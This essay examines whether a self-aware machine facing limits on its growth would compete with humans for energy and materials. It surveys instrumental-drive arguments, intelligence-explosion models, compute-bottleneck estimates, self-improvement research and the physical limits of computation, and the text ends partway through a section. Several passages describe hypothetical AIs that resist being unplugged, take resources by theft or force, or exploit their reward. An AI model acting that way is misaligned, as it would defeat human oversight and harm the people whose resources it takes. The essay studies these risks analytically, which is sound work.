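# Would a Limit on Its Growth Make a Self-Aware Machine Compete with Humans for Survival?

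## The argument and its steps

According to one common argument in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, a self-aware machine would have to compete with humans for survival because its growth has a limit. Such a machine would want to go on existing and to grow, but its growth would stop when it ran short of energy, land or materials. Humans also need these to live, so the machine and humans would compete for them. Critics answer that the growth has no practical limit, that the machine could find what it needs away from Earth, or that it would rather trade than fight.

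The argument requires only minimal self-awareness. A self-aware machine, in this sense, is an artificial agent that takes itself, its situation and its continued existence into account when it plans. A traveller who sets an alarm before an early flight plans this way, knowing that they would otherwise be asleep. Whether the machine also has conscious experience is a separate question, because a machine without feelings could still work out that someone intends to switch it off on Friday and that it needs until Sunday to finish its project.

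In steps, the argument runs:

1. A self-aware machine wants to continue and to grow.
2. Its growth meets a ceiling, a level that it cannot pass.
3. What it lacks at the ceiling is something humans also need, and one side's use takes it away from the other.
4. Neither sharing nor trade leaves enough for both.
5. So the machine competes with humans for survival.

The everyday version leaves out the fourth step, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Two villages can draw on one well for centuries if it holds enough water, or if they ration it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) numbered the premises of a related argument, about whether machines will become far more intelligent than people, so that critics could see which premise they had to deny. Numbering the steps helps here too, because some can be true while others are false.

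### Where the idea of explosive growth comes from

The idea of a machine whose ability grows very fast goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

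The underlying process is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces its own improvements. Similarly, a machinist can use a lathe to cut parts for a more accurate lathe, then use the new lathe to build the next. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid growth in ability that this might cause, since each gain could also speed up later gains.

Good does not argue from scarcity. The article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about competition. The machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes the passage with that condition, while Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. Six years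 earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. In a speed explosion, the designers get faster without getting cleverer. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and machines of human ability take over the designing, they will run twice as fast after two years. The next doubling then takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. The periods 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Either explosion could happen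 without the other. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop both at some finite level, but sees little reason to think human thought is anywhere near that level.

### Getting cleverer and getting bigger

"Growth" can mean two things that are easy to confuse in this argument. Capability growth is an increase in a machine's problem-solving ability, like a student learning long division without needing more food. Physical growth is an increase in the energy, matter and computing that the machine uses, like a bakery opening a second branch with the same recipes. The two often go together in AI, since developers use more computing to make machines more capable. But the argument depends on physical growth, because a machine that becomes more capable without using more resources doesn't take more from humans.

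Ceilings differ in a similar way. The speed of light caps how fast a signal can cross a computer, and more farmland would not change that. Further improvements may also become too hard to find (diminishing returns). In both cases, humans have nothing that would restart the machine's growth. Only a ceiling caused by a shortage of resources gives the machine a reason to look at what humans have. However, a machine that finds each improvement harder than the last might spend more energy on every attempt, and the slowdown in capability growth would then increase its demand for physical growth.

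### What the machine would want, and what would run short

The usual explanation of why a machine would want to survive or grow is that these are instrumental goals, which an agent has because they help it get whatever else it wants. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filling out a tax return. Few people have a drive to do this, but many do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

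Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies the idea to a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has a reason to get more computing power and money, which would help it win, and its goal doesn't rule out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It would also benefit from redesigning itself, which requires a precise model of its present design. On this account, a self-model comes with self-improvement, even if nobody set out to build one.

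The chess robot lacks alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals include what is good for humans. Human agents vary in the same way. For example, a financial adviser on commission wants clients to do well, but only until a client's gain would cost the adviser the commission.

A resource is rival if one party's use of it makes it unavailable to another, as with a parking space but not a recipe. Maize can be used for fuel or food, so using it for fuel can leave people hungry even if nobody wishes them harm. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites the role of biofuels in past famines as a case of basic needs competing with other uses.

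Competition is different from conflict. Two parties compete when one's gain of a resource leaves less for the other. They are in conflict when one uses force or coercion to settle who gets what. Two families who bid for the same house are competing, even if they like each other. If one family breaks in and changes the locks, they are in conflict. Omohundro's list of ways to get resources that others hold includes trade, manipulation, theft and murder, so it covers both competition and conflict.

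Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) state the scarcity step most plainly in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They locate the danger in AIs' indifference to people and dismiss a rebellion by resentful robots as science fiction. People need scarce resources to survive, and AIs may have other uses for those resources. A sufficiently advanced AI could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would probably die if another use of that energy served the AI's goals better than keeping them alive. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay on the same theme, also predicts that AIs will push humans out by competing for energy and minerals, without needing to fight them.

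### How each step can fail by itself

A machine might represent its own shutdown accurately and still be indifferent to it. *The Selfish Machine* reports one reason to expect this, which is that natural selection gave humans their drives for dominance but did not make AI systems. Defenders of the argument reply that instrumental goals need no evolutionary past, and Gallow examines this reply using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. A machine might also want to continue existing without wanting to grow. Chalmers allows that machines more intelligent than any human might decline to build successors because they see that successors are not in their interest. A machine that wants neither to continue nor to grow has no reason to seek energy, however scarce it is.

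A machine could also have the wish but face no limit on its growth, if it found new supplies as fast as it used up the old ones. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that finite energy rules this out for any growth that keeps compounding, and that AI could bring the limit forward from millennia to decades. Their result covers only sustained growth, so a machine that levels off early because it has enough would not reach the limit.

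The shortage might also be of something humans do not need to survive, such as advanced chips. In practice, the machine need not compete with humans even for energy if it draws on supplies they cannot reach, and Omohundro remarks that most resources are ultimately in space. *But why would the AI kill us?* answers that a machine can take energy from both the Sun and the living matter on Earth, as long as the living matter yields more energy than the machine uses to get it.

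Finally, even if the machine and humans want the same scarce thing, they may divide it or trade for it. Humans may even have something the machine needs. Samuel Butler guessed in 1863 that machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns this guess into a mathematical model of two populations. In the model, dependence favours helpful AIs only while humans direct their support to those AIs and the AIs still need it.

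Even if a step in the argument from scarcity fails, its conclusion could still be true, because a machine could have another motive to attack people. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives one that requires no shortage: people who have built one superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could build another, and the second might be a serious threat to the first.

### Two readings of a limit

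People draw opposite conclusions from the idea that a machine has a limit, largely because they have different limits in mind.

On what may be called the ability reading, a machine is dangerous if its capability stops growing too soon. A machine stuck near the human level would remain a rival because it would still need the same power stations and land as people. A machine with no such limit would eventually stop competing with people. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gives a reason in an interview with the consulting firm BCG, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He says that beings take most interest in others like themselves, as politicians do in politicians and frogs in frogs, because they can collaborate or compete with them. Superintelligent AIs would therefore mostly be interested in one another. He adds that people do not kill off ants merely because people are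 smarter.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also uses ants, but to argue the opposite. An AI would not need to be genocidal to harm humans, just as someone who removes an ant colony from the front lawn is not genocidal. Chalmers argues similarly that if a powerful system values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, humans should not expect to survive in the long run. People's indifference to ants protects the ants only where nobody wants the ground they live on. So the ant comparison can show that a superintelligence would leave people alone only if it is already clear that the machine would not want what people need.

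The appetite reading concerns how much the machine wants. A goal is satiable if a finite amount of resources fulfils it, and insatiable if more resources would always serve it further. A machine with only satiable goals can stop once they are met, while one with an insatiable goal takes everything within reach. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a human example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* A person wants only so much oxygen, but could go on improving the world for as long as there were ways to do it that took few resources. A person with both wants is insatiable overall. By the same reasoning, a machine that could meet nearly all of its goals with the output of a single nuclear power plant would still have a use for the rest of the universe if just one goal were insatiable.

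Bostrom argues that even a modest-looking goal can lead a machine to keep acquiring resources. A machine that has to make 32 paperclips could make them, check that there are 32, and then keep gathering resources to check again, since each check slightly raises the probability of success. This holds only if the machine doesn't have to give up anything that matters to it to get the extra resources. Bostrom adds that a machine that can't expand easily, or that has competitors of similar power, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more.

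Humans may be able to satisfy some of an AI's wants easily. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from whatever grades its work, which its developers could provide. Redwood does not expect this to work indefinitely, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity might take control anyway. An insatiable machine might also refuse even a small human request. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, points out that a billionaire does not hand over $77 just because the billionaire would hardly notice it.

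One reading concerns what a machine can do and the other what it wants, so they sometimes agree. An insatiable machine of roughly human ability is a rival on both readings, and a vastly more capable machine with small wants looks fairly safe on both, apart from Redwood's warning. The readings disagree about a machine of human ability that wants little, which is a rival on the ability reading but easy to satisfy on the appetite reading. They disagree most about a vastly capable, insatiable machine, which has lost interest in humans on the ability reading but is using their sunlight on the appetite reading.

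## Whether self-improvement runs into diminishing returns

The argument's second step requires a limit on the machine's growth, and the first limit might be the difficulty of further self-improvement. Each gain in ability helps the machine find the next one, but the next one may also be harder to find. Growth in ability speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

### Three growth curves

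A short equation shows how much turns on this. Let I be the machine's capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

Here c sets the overall pace, and the exponent k measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If capability starts at 1 and c is 0.5 per year, the machine at first gains half a unit per year, whatever k is. As its capability grows, the curves for different values of k separate.

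| Exponent k | Capability after t years | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/4)² | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 1 | e^(t/2) | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/4)² | 4 | 16 | infinite |

Suppose a machine's capability grows at a rate proportional to its current capability raised to the power k, starting at 50% a year. With k = 1, growth is exponential, and capability doubles about every 17 months. With k = 0.5, returns diminish, and the first three doublings take 20, 28 and 40 months. With k = 1.5, the first three doublings take 14, 10 and 7 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

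The slow curve never levels off, though, and after a century it reaches 676 times its starting level. Diminishing returns therefore don't amount to a limit on growth, which the argument from scarcity requires.

No real machine can follow the third curve to the end. A day and a half before year four, it would need a million times its starting capability, and it would have to double that in about ten hours. Improvements that require a new chip or a long experiment take longer than that, and finite energy would stop the process anyway.

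A ceiling M enters the equation as one more factor:

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ × (1 − I/M)

While I is small compared with M, the new factor is close to 1 and barely affects growth. As I approaches M, the factor falls to zero and growth stops, which gives an S-shaped curve. With k = 1.5 and a ceiling of 100, capability passes 60 shortly before year four, is about 73 in year four and reaches 99 about nine months later. Growth is fastest at 60, so capability is already more than halfway to the ceiling when growth begins to slow.

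Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, show that capability becomes infinite in finite time if it grows at least as fast as the equation with k above 1. With the numbers used here, their formula puts the latest possible date at 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or four years. If k is 1 or less and c stays bounded, capability can't become infinite in finite time. This is easiest to see at k = 1, where every doubling takes equally long and reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings.

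Jafari and colleagues also divide the exponent into a part that comes from better algorithms and parts that come from the extra computing, data and energy that a more capable machine brings in. Suppose algorithms contribute 0.8 and extra computing contributes 0.3. The total of 1.1 allows a runaway, but if computing stops growing, the total falls to 0.8. They prove that capping a data centre's power or bandwidth rules out a runaway, but the proof applies only if the remaining returns to capability are at most proportional.

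These conditions exclude an infinite value at a finite date. The exponential curve meets them, yet it still multiplies capability by 22,000 in twenty years. The exponent also depends on how one measures capability. Chalmers points out that an argument for explosive growth can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears linear.

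### The premises of the explosion

Chalmers asks the same question about generations of machines. The argument's first premise is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that someone will soon extend it to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that this AI will then lead to superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

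The second premise requires a method that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but doesn't meet this requirement, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer might not meet it either, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning to meet it, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

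The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Chalmers's example of how this might fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains add up to a ceiling about 21% above the starting point. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on, there is no ceiling, but the first doubling of intelligence takes about 620 generations. In practice, people might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

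Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but doubts that they would set in soon. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. This is some evidence of steep returns within the human range, but weaker evidence about a machine far above that range, which may already have found whatever someone like Turing would find.

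Human intelligence could also be near the highest level possible, or just short of the level needed to design something better. Chalmers finds both of these structural obstacles unlikely, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound.

An intelligence explosion might also fail to improve the abilities a machine would need to compete with humans. A machine could become superb at programming without getting better at science, diplomacy or war. Because of this correlation obstacle, a machine that can rewrite its own code might still be a weak rival if it can't secure a power supply.

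Finally, machines may be able to build better successors but not do so. A war might stop them, or people might. Chalmers adds that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because they run short of something such as energy, though foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of machines. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines won't want to continue.

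### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats self-improvement as a form of investment. A machine can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which let it think better. The return on cognitive reinvestment is how much thinking ability it gains by doing this.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first self-sustaining artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium and graphite, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out in stages, and each time the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After a final twelve-inch pull, it kept climbing. Each neutron was now producing 1.0006 new ones on average, and the level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut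 the reaction down.

Two features of the pile also apply to the equations above. A multiplication factor slightly below one produces a plateau, and one slightly above produces growth without a plateau, so a small change near the threshold can determine whether growth levels off. The speed of growth also depends on delays. A few of the pile's neutrons came from slow secondary decays, and without them the reaction would not have sustained itself. If the fast neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, a machine that improves by rewriting its software can build on each improvement much sooner than one that has to wait for a chip factory.

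Yudkowsky doesn't offer the uranium pile as evidence about AI. One large difference he notes is that an AI may look for a way around whatever is limiting it, while uranium does not push the control rod back out.

The return on self-improvement is an open question, and Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each equal step in a machine's performance requires exponentially more computing. For example, if a million units of work produce a performance of 6, putting those 6 units back into the work raises performance by less than three millionths. In an "intelligence combustion", AI adds gradually to a world economy that has long grown exponentially, and no single machine contributes more than a small fraction of the progress. In an "intelligence explosion", the return is well above one, and a machine soon outpaces everyone else.

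The case for the last possibility comes partly from human evolution. On Yudkowsky's admittedly oversimplified account, *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to achieve. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware. But this evidence only covers the rise to human intelligence, so, like the Turing example, it can't show how far the same returns continue.

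### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing against this picture since 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another, and keep the results secret until it can take over most industries. Tools have always helped to make better tools, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in history have had a large, lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

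Hanson's real-world example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If recursive improvement could put a small group far ahead of everyone else, this team seems to have had an excellent chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks a few key insights could not have been enough, because a useful tool also depends on thousands of small improvements that a large community of builders and users makes over time.

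Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools did not add enough to their makers' ability to build better tools. The team had the same brains however good its software became, whereas a self-improving AI can improve the intelligence it uses to make further improvements. Hanson doesn't see why this would give AIs a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later passage in which Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt that a small team's AI could overtake the world within days or months. He argues, for example, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years, and that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware.

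These are reasons to doubt a local explosion, in which one machine outgrows everything else, but much weaker reasons to expect growth to stop. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's earlier prediction that AI could shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. A thousand AI companies sharing their discoveries could together use up as much land and power as a single runaway machine, so someone can agree with Hanson and still worry about scarcity.

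### Whether thought can replace computing

Hanson's point about hardware has since become a statistical question. AI research needs computing as well as thinking, because researchers have to test their ideas. AI could supply much more thinking by running many copies of itself, but this helps only to the extent that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If research output depends equally on thinking and computing, computing is fixed and the elasticity is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the output. At an elasticity of one or more, output has no such limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below one and fixed computing, better software can cause an intelligence explosion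 only if proportional improvements get easier as algorithms improve. But then a fixed staff of human researchers could cause one without AI, which they find implausible.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that time. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that would suggest that one input can replace the other. The basic version of their model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes and an intelligence explosion looks possible.

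A second version counts experiments close to the size of the largest current models. When a company's best model needs ten times as much computing as the last, a full-scale test needs ten times as much too. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

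The data don't show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the version that depends most on the number of full-scale experiments has that number constant by assumption. The robustness checks are also less reassuring than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculate the price of computing differently, the basic estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

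If the lower estimates are right, a shortage of computing slows capability growth and makes an explosion less likely, which weakens the argument from scarcity. But a machine that can't think its way around the shortage has to get more chips and electricity to improve. This strengthens the argument, because the machine's capability would then depend on its physical growth.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when AI thinking can replace human thinking, leaving experiments aside. Earlier models add up research labour as if quantity could always make up for quality. They imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

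In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates even with fixed computing and a fixed human staff if AI improves fast enough in both the share of research tasks it can do and the amount of research it does per unit of computing. If only research per unit of computing improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only the share of tasks grows, AI has to spread the same computing over more and more tasks. Each improves fast enough if doubling the total research effort so far yields more than one doubling in return.

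Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The first estimate relies on how long a task can be before AI fails at it half the time, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. That length has doubled every four to seven months. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. It occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

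So on present evidence the chance is close to even, even before counting the experiments that Tadepalli leaves out. The model also assumes that each elasticity stays the same at every level of technology. We can therefore use it to predict whether growth would accelerate if present trends continued, but not whether those trends would last.

### Learning from one's own output

A machine also needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows why this is hard for a model that learns only from itself. A language model assigns probabilities to possible texts. If its successor trains only to imitate those probabilities, the best possible result is an exact copy, which is no better than the original.

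In practice the successor learns from a finite sample, which makes things worse. The process is like drawing 100 marbles from a bag of many colours, putting each one back before the next draw, and filling a new bag in the proportions drawn. Rare colours are sometimes missed, and then they are lost for good. Each round removes on average 1% of the bag's remaining diversity, so about 63% is gone after 100 rounds. If the sample size stays fixed, eventually only one colour remains.

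Outside information can prevent this even if its share of the mix keeps shrinking, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that blends some real data into each generation. If the real share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the model's initial error shrinks towards zero. If the share is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth and so on, half the error remains permanently. The difference arises because the sum of the shares grows without limit in the first case but not in the second.

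Correction also doesn't have to come from humans. A chess program can train entirely on games it plays against itself, because the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof however confident its author is. Zenil and colleagues therefore call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", and they consider recent systems such as Fable and Astra, which combine language models with other methods, better candidates for this kind of progress. The difficulty returns when a machine tries to improve at everything, since it then has to improve its own standards of success. A machine doing open-ended science must also decide what to measure and which experiments to run. So the limit applies to a machine cut off from the world, and a machine can get around it by building instruments, which takes materials and energy.

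Experiments with language models fit this account. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a technical overview from 2026, describes a model that improved reliably when trained on self-generated signals, then levelled off below what training with external labels achieved. In another case, a model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. It improved at first, but with longer training it learned to exploit the reward, and its performance suddenly collapsed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) links the shallowness of current self-modification to models' inability to predict the effects of changes to their own structure.

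Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that "self-improvement" covers two different things. In bounded self-refinement, a system gets better by a fixed outside standard, as when it rewrites code until the code passes a set of tests. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the method it uses to improve. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind. Improvement is strongest where a formal checker judges the result and weakest where the system judges itself. The survey covers only published work, so AI companies may be further along.

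If self-improvement levels off on a task with a fixed goal, that is poor evidence about whether open-ended self-improvement would level off too. A program that already passes every test can't score any higher on those tests, even if it could still become much better.

### The record so far

The case for doubting that AI can keep improving itself was easier to defend a year ago. In November 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had ever observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement. According to the paper, experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off, and humans had conceived every major design advance. El Louadi also reported that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021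 to 3.6 in 2025.

The MMLU figures don't show much about diminishing returns, because nobody can score above 100% on a test and gains have to shrink as scores approach the top. El Louadi's other main evidence is a smooth curve of falling prediction error, with no sign of a sudden acceleration. El Louadi calculated the curve from the growth of computing and a standard formula that links computing to error. Because the formula is smooth, the curve would have looked smooth however AI systems had performed.

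Some parts of the self-improvement loop do work, however. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithms that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. The gain was small, but AI had improved the process that makes AI. By 2026, Tadepalli notes, AI companies were reporting that AI sped up their own research. Each company publishes different statistics, and it is unclear whether these are the ones that matter for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

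One such statistic is the share of code that AI writes. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company adopted, according to an Anthropic essay that Chen and colleagues cite. Like a test score, this share can't go above 100%, so if its growth later slowed, that would not mean research was slowing.

Writing the code is also different from having the ideas, and the same essay describes AI as much further along in carrying out research than in choosing which problems matter.

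These reports describe AI speeding up parts of a process that people direct, which is compatible with El Louadi's claim that nobody has observed a self-sustaining loop. In Tadepalli's simulations, the odds that this process would keep accelerating without more people or computing are close to even.

A distant ceiling is even harder to detect. In the S-shaped equation with k = 1 and c = 0.5, capability after four years is 6.9 if the ceiling is 100, 7.3 if it is 1,000, 7.4 if it is 10,000, and also 7.4 if there is no ceiling. With a measurement error of a few per cent, no one could tell the last three cases apart.

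If capability follows an S-shaped curve on which yearly gains rise until it is halfway to its ceiling, a machine whose gains are still rising has at least as far to go as it has already come. Growth data can therefore rule out a nearby ceiling, but they can't show whether the ceiling is two times or a million times the machine's present level. A slowdown is also ambiguous, because one method may be reaching its limit just as researchers, or their machines, find another.

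## Physical limits on what a machine can compute

Growth data can't reveal a distant limit, but the laws of physics set several limits on computing. A computer uses energy, gives off heat, takes up space and sends signals no faster than light, and each of these restricts what it can do. The argument from scarcity depends on how near these limits are and whether a machine that reached one could get past it by taking something from humans.

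### The heat of erasing

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. For each bit (a single 0 or 1), the least possible heat is

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing a bit releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, traces this heat to the fact that two different states of a system of particles never become the same state. The information in an erased bit therefore has to go somewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, that motion is heat.

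At the Landauer limit, one watt (one joule per second) is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures every second. Actual chips do far less with a watt. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the most efficient AI chip at the time, Meta's MTIA, performed up to 2.1 × 10¹² arithmetic operations per second per watt on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives the rate of improvement as about 40% a year. At that pace, the best chips of late 2026 would perform an estimated 4 × 10¹² operations per second per watt. Each operation would then use as much energy as about 85 million erasures at the Landauer limit.

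Comparing the energy a chip uses per operation with the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, overstates the room for improvement, because one operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient the present kind of chip could become. Even a very simple circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each time. Each switch needs ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy to keep stray heat from corrupting the stored bits. Moving bits along the chip's wires also takes energy. The paper's central estimate of the maximum is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

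At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement takes about 16 years, so chips of this kind would reach their limit around 2039. The date is very rough because the plausible range for the transistors alone spans a factor of more than 3,000. But this limit is much closer than the others in this section. It is a limit on efficiency, so a machine that reached it could still compute more by using more electricity.

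### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so they can't be recovered from the output. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information because its input can always be recovered.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way round the limit. In a reversible computer, the outputs of each step determine its inputs. For example, a reversible gate can compute AND by taking three inputs, passing the first two through unchanged, and flipping the third if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts as 0, it comes out as the answer. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of reversible steps. The machine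 can then copy out its result and run the computation backwards to clear the intermediate values.

In exchange, the machine needs extra memory for the information it doesn't erase. It also needs adiabatic circuits, which recover the energy stored in a transistor that an ordinary chip would lose as heat. Ho and colleagues leave these circuits out of their estimate because they would require a substantial redesign. The machine also has to run slowly, because the heat from each step approaches zero only as the step takes longer and longer.

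Reversible computing can't eliminate all the energy that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information. Lloyd points out that a computer has to erase its errors to correct them, so even an otherwise reversible machine must use enough energy for at least one erasure per error. Reversible computing also shifts the machine's shortage from energy to material, because slow circuits each do less work and the machine needs more of them to produce the same total output.

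### Speed, memory and the ultimate laptop

A different limit concerns the energy a computer contains, whether or not it turns that energy into heat. The Margolus–Levitin theorem, named after Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, is usually read as a limit on speed:

operations per second ≤ 4E/h

A computer needs at least a time h/(4E) to move from its present state to one that is fully distinguishable from it, as a bit does when it changes from 0 to 1. Here E is the computer's average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows up to 6 × 10³³ operations per second. *Spacetime foam* (2008) reproduces the short proof of this theorem.

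The biophysicist Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit based on mass. By Einstein's formula, a mass m contains energy mc², and Bremermann's limit is mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics said Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle. The Margolus–Levitin formula gives a figure four times as high for the same kilogram.

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, shows that even this formula doesn't by itself limit a computer's speed. In Jordan's design, a quantum computer is in a blend of many successive steps. However many steps the calculation has, it passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, so the number of operations per second for each unit of energy can grow without limit. But the computer's internal clock needs about one quantum bit for each step, so a longer calculation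 needs a larger memory. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit also requires limits on how densely a machine can store information and how fast it can send it.

The Bekenstein bound, after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits storage. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

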